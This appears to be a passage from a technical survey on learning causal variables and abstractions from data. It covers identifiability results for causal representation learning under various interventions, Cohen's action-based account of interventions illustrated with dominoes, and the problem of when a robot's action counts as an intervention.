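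This is good evidence for the grouping step but no evidence for the experimental step, because nobody can set the winds over the Pacific. Chalupka and colleagues propose running the experiments in a climate simulator. They also point out that sea temperature affects the wind, a feedback that the theorem does not cover. The method still relied on people to choose the region, the time delay, the number of groups, and wind as the cause.

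### Learning the map between models

Other methods keep the idea of merging states with equal effects but change what a person must provide. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) introduces a method that compresses a cause while preserving its control over an effect. If the user puts all the weight on control and asks for as many values as there are distinct effects, which requires knowing that number, the method finds the same groups as causal feature learning.

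Methods that relate whole causal models tend to need even more information. Buchholz and colleagues cite a method from Zennaro and colleagues (2023), applied to electric-vehicle battery manufacturing, that completes an abstraction someone has partly specified. Kekić and colleagues (2024) learn both a reduced model and its intervention map, but they need data from interventions on the detailed system and a target variable for the reduced model to explain. Saulus and colleagues find that the 2025 methods they review for learning maps between two models all require data or distributions from both levels. In the lamp example, someone would need to have already recorded N. That is reasonable for a factory with both detailed and summary records, but an agent with a camera has only the detailed level.

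Some of the 2025 work also assumes a lot about the mechanisms. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025), for example, assumes that noise is simply added to each mechanism's output and that the graph accounts for every independence in the data. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) addresses the different task of converting detailed data into simple variables and then inferring the causal effects among them. Such inference usually assumes that merged states have the same effects, and the paper considers a weaker version of this assumption that can be checked against data.

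Saulus and colleagues drop the requirement for high-level data and learn the simple model from detailed data alone. Instead, they assume that the detailed system has a low-rank structure, which roughly means that many variables exert their influence through a few underlying quantities. They also adapt an "anchor" assumption from topic modelling, where an anchor is a word that appears in only one topic and so identifies it. This removes the need for an expert to name the variables, but someone still has to judge whether the system fits these assumptions.

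The most direct approach for an agent is to learn coarse variables that predict the results of its own actions. *QCC-WM* (2026) does this for visual scenes, but presents its variables as aids to prediction, not as the true causes. It notes that neither feeding actions into the model nor intervening inside it guarantees that the variables are identifiable. The two-route test doesn't guarantee this either, because it only compares one model with another. Two models that an agent learned from the same experience could pass the test and both be wrong.

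## What data are enough to recover hidden causal variables?

Suppose a camera's images depend on only two hidden variables, the brightness of a lamp and the height of a window blind, and these vary independently. There are no causal links between them to find, so the agent only has to recover the variables themselves. Even this is impossible if the agent can only observe, however many images it collects.

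### A rotation that leaves no trace

Suppose the variables, Z1 and Z2, are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Plotting one against the other gives a round cloud of points. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees produces two new variables, (Z1 − Z2)/√2 and (Z1 + Z2)/√2. These are also independent standard Gaussians, so the cloud looks the same. A learner that uses the new pair can account for the images perfectly by treating the reverse rotation as part of the mixing function. But its variables are wrong, because turning up the lamp alone changes both of them.

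The same trick works for any independent continuous variables if the mixing function can be any smooth, invertible function. Suppose brightness and height are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and at some moment brightness is 0.84 and height is 0.5.

1. Replace each value by the standard Gaussian value of the same rank. Brightness becomes 1, because 84% of standard Gaussian values lie below 1, and height becomes 0.
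2. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees, which turns (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71).
3. Convert both numbers back by rank, which gives 0.76 and 0.76.

The new variables are again independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. Turning the lamp up from 0.5 to 0.84 while the blind stays at 0.5 raises both new variables from 0.5 to 0.76. Other angles work too, so there are infinitely many such pairs. *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (Hyvärinen and Pajunen, 1998) proved that the problem always has infinitely many solutions unless something restricts the mixing function.

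A method that looks only for independent variables can mistake a pixel's brightness for a hidden variable. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) reviews the Darmois construction, which can take the brightness of one pixel as the first variable. The second variable, which is guaranteed to be independent of the first, is then the rank of another pixel's brightness among all images in which the first pixel is equally bright.

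Causal relations between the variables make the problem harder. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) points out that a learner can always use a model's noise terms as its variables and report no causal relations between them. In the example of the cup on the platform, the learner would use A and B − A instead of A and B.

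Many researchers nevertheless hoped that neural networks would find the right variables in practice. They trained variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then rebuild it, and added penalties that pushed those numbers towards independence. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a version of the impossibility result and tested six such methods. They trained more than 12,000 models, running each method on seven sets of simple images with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds. They scored the models with six measures of how well each learned number tracked one true factor, such as an object's shape or position.

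On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The rest came from the random seed. Some runs recovered the true factors well, but Locatello and colleagues found no way to identify those runs without labels for the factors. They also tried reusing settings that had scored well elsewhere, but when both the data set and the measure were new, these settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model only 55% of the time. The study used simple images, and the theorem does not rule out methods whose assumptions happen to suit the data. Still, the study was a turning point, and later theorems on causal variables usually state at the start which extra data or assumptions make the problem solvable.

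### Clues from time, pairs and second sensors

The rotation argument assumes that each image is a separate draw from the same distribution. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains that the order of the images in time can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the lamp's brightness changes slowly and has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value a second earlier, while the blind's position changes quickly and has a correlation of only 0.1. The rotated variables are still independent of each other at any one moment, but each has a correlation of 0.4 with the other's value a second earlier, whereas the true variables have no such correlation.

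This clue doesn't help if the lamp and the blind change at the same pace. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) proves that time order is enough to recover noise-free Gaussian signals if each has a different pattern of correlation with its own past. The theorem also requires the signals to be independent of one another, which causal variables usually are not. Methods such as CITRIS and BISCUIT combine time order with information about an agent's actions.

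Before-and-after pairs, which Brehmer and colleagues used, give more direct evidence. If only the lamp changes between two images, only one of the true variables changes, but both of the rotated variables change. With many such pairs, a learner can look for the description in which the fewest variables change at once. Everything else, including the noise, has to stay the same within a pair. Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) object in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* that such pairs are hard to obtain because they require direct control over the hidden variables.

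A second sensor can also help. If a camera and a microphone both register a machine's speed but only the camera registers the lighting, comparing their recordings helps separate speed from lighting. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) lists multiple views and general changes in distribution among the ways to recover hidden variables without labelled interventions.

### What an intervention reveals

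Most theorems on interventions assume weaker data than before-and-after pairs. The learner has a separate data set for each set of conditions, and images are not paired across data sets. It usually also has passive data.

In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) worked out what can be recovered from such data when both the causal model and the mixing are linear. In the earlier example of the platform and the cup, A has variance 1 and B is A plus noise of variance 1. The agent sees neither A nor B, only the readings of two sensors, X1 = A + B and X2 = A + 2B.

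With Gaussian noise, a pair of readings becomes less likely as the sum A² + (B − A)² grows. Each term is the square of one mechanism's noise. Since A = 2X1 − X2 and B = X2 − X1, the sum equals 13X1² − 16X1X2 + 5X2², which the agent can calculate from the inverse of the sensors' covariance matrix. But the agent cannot tell from this expression which two squares were added, because rotating the noise terms gives other pairs with the same sum. Interventions supply the information needed to identify the original pair.

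| Data set | Sum of squares | What the agent can calculate | Change from the passive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | A² + (B − A)² | 13X1² − 16X1X2 + 5X2² | None |
| Someone reduces A's variance to 1/4 | 4A² + (B − A)² | 25X1² − 28X1X2 + 8X2² | 3(2X1 − X2)² |
| Someone sets B at random, with variance 1 | A² + B² | 5X1² − 6X1X2 + 2X2² | −8X1² + 10X1X2 − 3X2² |

The intervention on A changes only one of the two squares, so the change is a multiple of that square. That square contains 2X1 − X2, the formula for A. The agent has therefore recovered A, up to scale, without observing it.

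The intervention on B replaces (B − A)² with B², so the change involves two squares. Squires and colleagues prove that, for any number of variables, the change in the inverse covariance has rank 1, meaning it involves one square, if the target has no causes or if the intervention changes only the target's noise. Otherwise, it has rank 2.

The algorithm begins with a data set whose change has rank 1, which reveals a variable without causes. It then sets that direction aside and looks for another data set whose remaining change has rank 1. All causes of the variable targeted by that intervention must be among the variables already found. In the example, this second step recovers B only up to an unknown multiple of A, as B + cA. A perfect intervention on B resolves this because it sets B at random, which leaves B uncorrelated with A. B + cA is then uncorrelated with A only if c is 0.

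In this setting, passive data and one perfect intervention on each variable are enough. In the worst case, that many interventions are also necessary. If the agent had only the first two rows of the table, the independent variables A and B − A would fit both data sets as well as A and B do. Squires and colleagues give a similar numerical example, in which a model with an arrow and a model without one produce identical covariances both before and after an intervention on the cause. A single intervention would settle the direction of the arrow if the agent could observe A and B directly, but when the variables are hidden, the agent also has to rule out other choices of variables.

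*Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) extends the result to systems with more hidden variables than sensors. The method uses features of the data beyond variances and covariances, but still needs one perfect intervention per hidden variable in the worst case.

### Cameras are not linear

The pixel values in a camera image depend nonlinearly on the positions of objects. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) allows any smooth mixing function from which the variables can in principle be recovered, but assumes that the hidden causal model is linear with Gaussian noise.

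The proof compares how likely the same image is in two data sets. The mixing function stretches and squeezes the space of images equally in both, so its effect cancels when one probability is divided by the other. If an intervention reduces A's variance from 1 to 1/4, the logarithm of this ratio is ln 2 − 1.5A² for every image, whatever the mixing function. A classifier trained to tell which data set an image came from therefore has to learn the size of A. As in the linear case, one perfect intervention per variable is enough, and the learner does not have to know which variable each intervention targeted.

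Von Kügelgen and colleagues drop the assumption about the causal model too. For two hidden variables, they again need only passive data and one perfect intervention on each, as long as the mechanisms do not match each other in an unlikely way. For more variables, they need two different perfect interventions on each. Suppose one experiment draws the cup's height from a normal distribution with mean 0 and another from one with mean 1, both with variance 1. When the agent divides an image's probability density in the second data set by its density in the first, the mixing function and all the other mechanisms cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is the cup's height minus 1/2. Comparing one experiment with passive data is less informative, because the ratio would also depend on whatever usually determines the cup's height.

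To make this comparison, the agent has to know which two data sets share a target. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) points out that for single-node interventions, this is the same as knowing every target apart from the variables' names. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) shows that the agent does not need this knowledge if it also has passive data.

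Even then, the learner recovers each variable only up to a change of scale, which may be nonlinear. It might learn the logarithm of a distance instead of the distance. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that more interventional data of this kind would not determine the scale. The graph and a standard measure of how strongly one variable influences another do not depend on the scale.

### Soft interventions and several targets at once

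An agent that does not yet know what the variables are would find it hard to perform perfect interventions on one variable at a time. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore study data sets in which any number of mechanisms may change and every variable may still depend on its causes. They assume linear mixing, a linear causal model and mostly non-Gaussian noise.

With as many sufficiently varied data sets as there are variables, the learner can recover the whole graph, but it may not be able to separate a variable from one of its causes. Suppose A affects the cup's height, B, so that B is A plus noise in one data set and 2A plus noise in another. Then B − A/2 is 0.5A plus noise in the first and 1.5A plus noise in the second. Both B and B − A/2 have an arrow from A, so the learner cannot tell which of them is the cup's height.

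This ambiguity arises whenever a cause of a variable also directly affects everything that the variable affects. The cup affects no other variable, so the condition holds automatically. If the cup also cast a shadow whose length depended on B and not directly on A, the ambiguity would go away, because replacing B with B − A/2 would require an extra arrow from the platform to the shadow. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that more soft interventions cannot remove the ambiguity. They also find that *d* varied data sets in which many mechanisms change at once are enough for *d* variables, whereas soft interventions on one variable at a time can require a number of data sets that grows with *d*².

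Perfect interventions can resolve the ambiguity even when each one targets several unknown variables. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) proved this for linear mixing. Suppose three data sets intervene on variables 1 and 2, on 1 and 3, and on 2 and 3. The changes in log probability add up across the targeted variables, so adding the first two changes and subtracting the third leaves twice the change due to variable 1. This works if each variable gets the same new mechanism every time it is targeted, and if the sets of targets differ enough for such sums to isolate every variable. That takes at least as many data sets as variables.

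*Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (Bing, Ninad and colleagues, 2023) shows that fewer data sets can be enough when interventions hold their target variables constant. In its example, three data sets each fix two of three variables, so only one variable varies in each. If the learner instead describes the data using mixtures of these variables, all three mixtures may vary in every data set. The correct description is the one in which the fewest variables vary. With 1,000 variables, 20 well-chosen data sets can be enough.

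| Result | Mixing | Causal model | Data the learner needs | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | Passive data and one perfect intervention per variable | Variables and graph |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Any smooth, invertible function | Linear, Gaussian noise | Passive data and one perfect intervention per variable | Variables and graph |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any smooth, invertible function | Any | Two perfect interventions per variable, in known pairs | Graph, and variables up to a nonlinear change of scale |
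| Varıcı and colleagues | Any smooth, invertible function | Any | Passive data and two perfect interventions per variable, in unknown pairs | Graph, and variables up to a nonlinear change of scale |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | Linear | Linear, non-Gaussian noise | As many varied data sets as variables; changes may be soft | Graph, but some variables remain mixed with their causes |
| Varici and colleagues, perfect interventions | Linear | Any, with additive noise | Passive data and at least as many data sets as variables, with several unknown targets in each | Variables and graph |
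| Varici and colleagues, soft interventions | Linear | Any | The same, but with soft interventions | Which variables are upstream of which; each variable remains mixed with those upstream of it |
| Bing and colleagues | Linear | Any, with additive noise | Interventions that hold several targets constant; the number can grow with log *d* | Variables |

All of these results also rely on technical conditions, such as that an intervention really changes its target's distribution.

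### Recovering many variables from few data sets

Identifiability theorems assume unlimited data. Finite data never fully determine a nonlinear map. *InfluenceField* (2026) notes that another smooth map can agree with the right one at every recorded point and still mix the variables everywhere else. Even linear problems can need a lot of data. Squires and colleagues used between 1 million and 100 million samples simulated from a model based on lung cancer cells.

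Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026), in *Beyond identifiability*, calculated how errors shrink with sample size in the linear case with very few data sets. They assume that each intervention freezes its targets, cutting them off from their causes and removing their noise. Many variables may be frozen in each data set, and the learner does not know which. For any two variables, at least one data set must have the first frozen but not the second, and at least one must have the second frozen but not the first.

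For example, four data sets can be enough for six variables:

| Data set | Frozen variables | Variables that still vary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L, M, N | P, Q, R |
| 2 | L, P, Q | M, N, R |
| 3 | M, P, R | L, N, Q |
| 4 | N, Q, R | L, M, P |

Because the mixing is linear, each variable moves the sensor readings in its own direction. The readings in data set 3 therefore fill a three-dimensional space spanned by the directions of L, N and Q, and those in data set 4 fill one spanned by the directions of L, M and P. The two spaces share only L's direction.

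The learner does not have this table, but it can work it out. It measures the dimension of each space and of the overlap between spaces. In this case every space has three dimensions, any two share exactly one, and no three share any. Only one pattern of frozen variables fits these numbers, apart from the variables' names. The method of Lee and colleagues then goes through three steps:

1. Work out from the overlaps which variables each data set froze.
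2. For each variable, find the one direction shared by all the data sets in which it varies. Together these directions give the mixing function, and reversing it gives the variables.
3. Find the graph by comparing passive data from two periods with different amounts of noise.

The third step avoids the rotation problem. Suppose the platform's noise variance is 1 in the first period and 4 in the second, while the cup's own noise has variance 1 in both. Many pairs of combinations of A and B are uncorrelated in one period or the other, but only A and B − A are uncorrelated in both. We can infer from B − A that B depends on A with weight 1. If both noise variances had grown by the same factor, other pairs would also have been uncorrelated in both periods. The theorem therefore requires each variable's noise variance to change by a different factor between the periods.

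Lee and colleagues prove that the average error in the mixing directions is at most a constant times √(*r* log(*pn*)/*n*), where *n* is the total number of samples, *p* is the number of sensor readings in each sample, and *r* is the largest number of variables that vary in any one data set. Halving this bound takes roughly four times as much data. Halving the bound in an earlier guarantee they cite, for interventions on single variables, takes about 16 times as much. The number of sensor readings has little effect on the bound because it appears only inside the logarithm. The learner also recovers the exact graph with probability at least 1 − 1/(*pn*), provided every causal weight is large enough to detect. The smallest detectable weight is proportional to √(*d*² log(*pn*)/*n*), where *d* is the number of hidden variables, so detecting the same weight among twice as many variables requires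 about four times as many samples.

These formulas show how the amount of data needed grows, but they omit the constants, so they do not give the number of images an agent would need. The bound for the mixing directions also seems higher than the stated model requires, since without sensor noise, three typical readings would determine a three-dimensional space exactly. Sample size matters more for the graph, because the agent has to estimate variances and covariances to find it.

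Recovering six variables from four interventional data sets is consistent with the proof by Squires and colleagues that each variable may need its own intervention, because their proof applies when every intervention has a single target. Five such interventions can reach at most five of the six variables, and the agent may then be unable to tell the sixth from a mixture of variables. The four interventions in the table above together reach every variable twice.

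Each variable needs a distinctive pattern of being frozen in some data sets and left alone in others. The number of possible patterns grows very quickly with the number of data sets, so the number of data sets only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of variables. Four data sets can distinguish at most six variables, ten can distinguish 252, and 20 can distinguish more than 180,000. As Lee and colleagues note, no method could do better than logarithmic growth in general, even with all the variables observed and all the targets known.

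Having several targets is probably not enough by itself to reduce the number of data sets needed. Varici and colleagues also allow several targets, but they randomise them instead of freezing them, and their theorem requires as many data sets as variables. Freezing a variable removes a direction of variation from the data, which is easy to detect with perfect sensors. With a real camera, pixel noise would make the readings vary slightly in every direction, so the agent would have to decide which small variations to ignore.

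### Which assumptions can an agent check?

In the linear case, an agent can find the number of hidden variables by counting the independent directions in its readings, provided it has at least as many sensors as variables. Squires and colleagues show that if every intervention has a single target, the agent can also work out which data sets share a target. It can then notice if some variable has never been targeted.

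Squires and colleagues also provide a statistical test for whether an intervention had a single target. If the change in the inverse covariance has rank above 2, more than one mechanism must have changed. A robot that knocked the lamp while lifting the cup could use this test to detect that it had changed more than the cup. Freezing is also detectable because it reduces the number of directions in which the readings vary.

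The agent has fewer checks available in nonlinear systems, but it can compare how well different models fit. Von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated 50 systems with two hidden variables and fitted models with correct and incorrect causal graphs and intervention targets. The correct model usually gave the best predictions on new data, and only correct models recovered the variables reliably. With many variables, there would be too many candidate models to try them all.

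An agent can avoid some assumptions by collecting more data. The proof by von Kügelgen and colleagues assumes that the influences along different causal paths never cancel exactly, which is hard to verify. Varıcı and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary if the agent also has passive data.

The agent also has to make assumptions about its camera without verifying them. All the theorems on separate data sets assume that the mixing function stays the same across data sets. All except the one by Leyes Carreno and colleagues also assume that every image contains enough information to recover every variable. A cup hidden behind a box breaks this second assumption, and the agent may not be able to tell from the image that the cup is there.

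It is also hard to tell whether an intervention was perfect. For example, if a robot slips a random number of books under the cup, it intervenes softly on B but perfectly on B − A. Both descriptions fit the data. A learner that assumes perfect interventions will therefore choose A and B − A and report no arrow between them, and more images will not change its answer. If the robot instead uses its gripper to hold the cup at random heights above the floor, the learner will choose A and B.

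A robot that can do both is better off, because its data would at least show that the assumption is false. No single choice of variables makes both the books and the gripper perfect interventions.

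## When does an agent's action count as an intervention?

Slipping a random number of books under the cup is a perfect intervention on B − A and a soft one on B. The arm moves the same way under either description, so the movement alone does not determine which intervention took place. A robot can act only by moving, so it must still work out which interventions its movements correspond to before it can use a causal model to predict their effects.

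### What a motor command sets

An agent can learn to predict the results of its commands before it knows whether they count as interventions. Suppose it records its situation, its command and what happened next. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) points out that if the record covers the full state, and nothing hidden influences both the command and the result, then what followed a command in the past is also what the agent should expect from choosing it now. In that case, the agent needs only ordinary prediction. *WhatIf* (2026), a method for robot manipulation, relies on the same equality. The equality fails if, for example, a human operator steered the robot using a camera view that the record leaves out. The record also has no data on commands that nobody ever gave in that situation.

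In this way, the agent learns the effect of do(elbow command = 2 degrees), but not the effect of do(cup = on the left shelf), which many different sequences of commands could bring about. The second kind of knowledge is useful because the agent can combine what it learns. If every action replaces the mechanism of exactly one variable, the agent can predict the effect of a combination it has never tried from mechanisms it learned separately. Ten such yes-or-no actions allow 1,024 combinations, but the agent has to learn only ten replacements.

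Some animals may already treat their own actions as interventions. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) describes an experiment in which rats learned that a light brought both a noise and food. When the rats later pressed a lever that made the noise, they searched for food less eagerly than when they heard the noise without pressing anything. A noise is evidence of the light only if the lever didn't cause it, so the rats behaved as if they knew they had made the noise themselves. They had pressed the lever by accident, so the experiment doesn't show that rats can intervene on purpose.

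### Cohen's definition, step by step

Cohen starts with behaviour and introduces variables later. When a robot runs a policy until it stops, the world goes from any starting state to some end state, so an *action* is a map from states to states. Doing one action after another gives another such map.

The robot then stands back while a *process* runs, such as a row of dominoes falling or a patient's body responding to a drug. The process is a map from states to outcomes. For an action a and a starting state x, the *outcome* is one followed by the other:

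outcome of a from x = process(a(x))

This gives a result for every starting state. To ask what would have happened if the robot had acted differently, one applies a different action to the same x.

The robot cannot represent the world in full, so it has a simpler model with its own states, actions and process. Cohen calls the model accurate if two equations hold for every state x and every action a:

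simplify(a(x)) = a′(simplify(x))

simplify(process(x)) = process′(simplify(x))

In these equations, a′ and process′ are the model's versions of the action and the process, and "simplify" turns a real state or outcome into its counterpart in the model. This is the two-route test for abstractions, except that one route now includes a physical action by the robot. Suppose the model includes only which dominoes are standing. If the robot's sleeve knocks over one domino whenever the robot removes another, the first equation fails. If the dominoes are sometimes too far apart to hit each other, the second fails, because the model leaves out spacing.

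Defining actions as maps on the full state also removes the ambiguity in intervening on total cholesterol, since a drug that raises HDL and a drug that raises LDL are different maps. Cohen concedes that this definition is impractical for most scientific uses, where nobody can write down the full state.

The robot gets variables by splitting the outcome into parts, such as one variable for each domino. Some combinations of values may be impossible. For example, two dominoes can't occupy the same place, and a fixed amount of gas allows only certain combinations of temperature, pressure and volume. Cohen concludes that good causal variables often can't be recombined freely, although many methods for learning representations try to fill the whole space of possible values or judge a representation by whether its variables can be recombined this way.

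After an action, one variable *determines* another if a single rule gives the second from the first, whatever state the action started from. A later action can break this rule, but an earlier one can't, because the rule holds for every state the earlier action could have produced. A *mechanism* is a rule that survives many later actions, and a *surgical intervention* is an action that breaks exactly one mechanism and replaces it with a new one.

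### Three dominoes

The robot's set-up skill builds a row of three dominoes, numbered from left to right, and selects domino 1 to be pushed to the right. The robot can then change something before the push. A domino counts as fallen if it tips over, and a missing domino counts as not fallen.

| After the set-up, the robot | Which dominoes fall | "2 falls if and only if 1 does" | "3 falls if and only if 2 does" | "3 falls if and only if 1 does" |
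|---|---|---|---|---|
| does nothing more | 1, 2 and 3 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| removes domino 2 | 1 | Broken | Holds | Broken |
| puts a barrier between 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 | Holds | Broken | Broken |
| selects domino 2 to be pushed to the right | 2 and 3 | Broken | Holds | Broken |
| selects domino 3 to be pushed to the left | 1, 2 and 3 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| selects domino 3 to be pushed to the left and puts a barrier between 2 and 3 | 3 | Holds | Broken | Broken |

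All three rules hold after the set-up alone, and so does the rule that domino 3 always falls. A rule can therefore determine an outcome without being a mechanism. The later actions show which rules count as mechanisms. The rule linking 3 to 2 still holds after the agent removes domino 2, while the rule linking 3 to 1 does not.

Removing domino 2 is surgical if the robot's model is the chain 1 → 2 → 3. It replaces the rule for domino 2 with "2 does not fall" and leaves the rule for domino 3 unchanged. A model in which domino 1 knocks over both of the others would fit the untouched row equally well, but in that model the removal changes the rules for both domino 2 and domino 3. A robot that prefers surgical actions will choose the chain.

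Selecting domino 2 for the push breaks both the rule for domino 2 and the rule that domino 1 falls. Adding a fourth variable for the selected push fixes this as long as all pushes go to the right, because the robot then changes only that variable.

The repair fails if the agent pushes domino 3 to the left. All three dominoes still fall when there is no barrier, but the barrier now has a different effect. It keeps domino 3 standing when the push comes from the left, and domino 2 when the push comes from the right. The arm movement that places the barrier is therefore an intervention on domino 3 in the first context and on domino 2 in the second. The arrows run 1 → 2 → 3 in the first context and 3 → 2 → 1 in the second, so a single graph would need arrows in both directions. Cohen concludes that agents need a more general structure than a graph, one that keeps track of actions and their order.

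Cohen observes that interventions on separate mechanisms commute, while interventions on the same variable overwrite each other. For example, the robot can remove domino 2 and add the barrier in either order with the same result, but if it selects domino 1 for the push and then selects domino 3, only the last choice counts. An agent could look for these patterns before it knew what its variables were, though they are only clues. The set-up skill, for instance, overwrites all earlier actions but is not an intervention on any one domino.

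Structural causal models are a special case in which all these relations are simple. In the model A := U1, B := A + U2, a state contains the two noise values and one slot for each variable, which holds either the variable's usual mechanism or a fixed number. The process solves the equations. If U1 is 1, U2 is 0.5 and both slots hold their usual mechanisms, the outcome is A = 1 and B = 1.5. The action do(B = 5) writes 5 into the slot for B, which gives A = 1 and B = 5. Combining it with do(A = 2) gives A = 2 and B = 5 in either order, but do(B = 3) after do(B = 5) replaces the 5 with 3.

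Cohen's maps are deterministic. One could put probabilities on the states, but Cohen doesn't work out what a robot should believe about a domino hidden behind a box. Cohen also assumes that every action is always available, and doesn't settle which imaginary actions a model may include, such as removing the moon to see what happens to the tides, or how many later actions a rule must survive to count as a mechanism. The paper has no learning algorithm, and a given system may not have surgical actions for a robot to find.

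### How Sofia could never be wrong

An older definition, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, counts a decision as a direct intervention on X if the decision affects everything else only through X. To check this condition, the agent must already know what X affects, which is what it was intervening to learn.

Jørgensen and colleagues formalized this old worry as a theorem. Sofia's first objection to Omar, that B had not ended up at 5, was fair because anyone could check it. Her second objection, that A had also changed, relied on her own model, in which setting B does not change A.

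The theorem uses two definitions. An *interpretation* is a rule that specifies which interventions, if any, each real action counts as. Without one, a causal model has no testable implications for actions. A model is *interventionally valid* under an interpretation if its prediction is right whenever an action counts as one of its interventions.

Under Sofia's interpretation, which looks like the textbook definition, an action counts as an intervention if it gives the target variables the stated new mechanisms, leaves the other mechanisms unchanged, and creates no dependence that the graph rules out. These conditions are all met exactly when the result equals the model's prediction, so a wrong prediction can only show that the action was some other intervention.

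One might hope to escape by choosing a better rule. Jørgensen and colleagues list four properties that a sensible rule should have:

- D1: If an action produces exactly the distribution that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- D2: An action never counts as two interventions with different predictions.
- D3: Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
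- D4: An action that creates a dependence ruled out by the graph counts as no intervention.

Any rule with all four properties agrees with Sofia's on every action that changes something. Omar's second action, which left B at 5 and A at 1, shows why. If Sofia counts it as do(B = 5), then by D3 that verdict must stand when she also considers do(A = 1, B = 5). By D1, the action counts as this new intervention too, because it matches perfectly. By D2, the two interventions must then make the same prediction. But do(B = 5) predicts that A will vary around 0, while do(A = 1, B = 5) fixes A at 1, so Sofia has to withdraw her first verdict.

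The same argument works in general because a perfectly matching intervention always exists. If the result respects the graph, as D4 requires, one can split it into a mechanism for each variable and define an intervention that sets all of those mechanisms at once. This rules out any interpretation of the action that predicts a different result. So every model that fits the passive data, including the one in which B causes A, also fits the results of every experiment.

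### Ways out of the circle

At least one of the four properties has to go, and each escape has a price.

A rule that accepts only perfect interventions gives up D1. It treats any variable that still depends on its causes as untouched. If an action raises LDL, the rule counts it as an intervention on total cholesterol, and a model that misjudges the effect on heart disease is refuted. Sofia's rule would have saved that model by counting the action as an intervention on heart disease too. But a rule that accepts only perfect interventions excludes soft ones. A campaign that persuades doctors to prescribe a drug more often would not count as an intervention, so the model would make no prediction about it. A model can also fail when a single action sets one variable outright and softly changes another, because the rule ignores the soft change.

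A second rule drops D2 and lets an action count as every intervention whose changes it includes. Omar's second action then counts as do(A = 1), as do(B = 5) and as both together. Sofia's forecast for do(B = 5) was wrong, so her model fails. The model in which B causes A also fails, because it predicts that do(A = 1) leaves B varying around 0. Under this rule, a robot will refute every model it has unless each of its available actions changes only one mechanism at a time.

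The second rule can even reverse an arrow. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two coins, where the first is fair and the second agrees with it 60% of the time. Suppose the first coin influences the second, but the available actions have unusual effects. An action that fixes the second coin at heads also makes the first land heads 60% of the time, while an action that fixes the first leaves the second fair. One would expect these results if the second coin influenced the first, and only that reversed model is valid under the rule. The example is contrived, but an agent could not tell this from its data.

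The third rule counts only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention, and gives up both D1 and D2. This matches common sense. A study of smoking would be little use if the participants took up exercise to compensate, because smoking and exercising is not the simplest way to smoke. But "simple" is hard to define. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine six places to stand, three on the left and three on the right. On the left, the outer two places give a reward and the middle one gives a penalty, so someone who picks a left-hand place at random wins two times out of three. Does the model "going left wins two times out of three" make correct predictions?

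| Measure of simplicity | Simplest way to go left | How often it wins | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The less specific, the simpler | Pick any left-hand place at random | Two times out of three | Passes |
| The fewer steps, the simpler | Walk to the middle place, which is nearest | Never | Fails |

The measure has to come from outside the model, because counting the variables that an action changes according to the model would bring back the circularity. Philosophers face a similar problem with sentences such as "if Otto had come, the party would have been lively". David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker analysed these by asking what happens in the most similar possible world where Otto comes, and critics objected that nobody can say what makes worlds similar. Pearl holds that causal models avoid the problem because they rest on mechanisms. Jørgensen and colleagues reply that the problem returns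 when someone has to decide which real action do(X = x) refers to.

The remaining two escapes are weaker. Without D4, an action can refute a model by creating a dependence that the graph rules out, but if the graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, it rules out no dependence, so no action can refute it. Jørgensen and colleagues construct a rule without D3 only to show that such a rule is possible, and don't expect anyone to use it.

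### Starting from the actions

In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) avoid the circle by reversing the order of explanation. They picture a box with a row of dials and a row of knobs, and ask how anyone could tell whether knob 3 intervenes on dial 3 alone. One could trace the wires inside the box, but something like gross national product has no wires. One could also study only how the knobs affect the dials, which is safe but gives up on understanding how the dials affect each other.

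Their own answer takes a set of *elementary actions* as given and defines causation from them. X causes Y if every elementary action either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or preserves X and changes the relation. For example, a child releases a ball on a sloping track, and a sensor measures its speed at the bottom. An older child starts the ball higher up, which changes the starting positions but not how speed depends on position. Moving the sensor changes how speed depends on position but not the starting positions, so position causes speed. To change the speeds while preserving how position depends on speed, an agent would have to combine two actions carefully tuned to each other.

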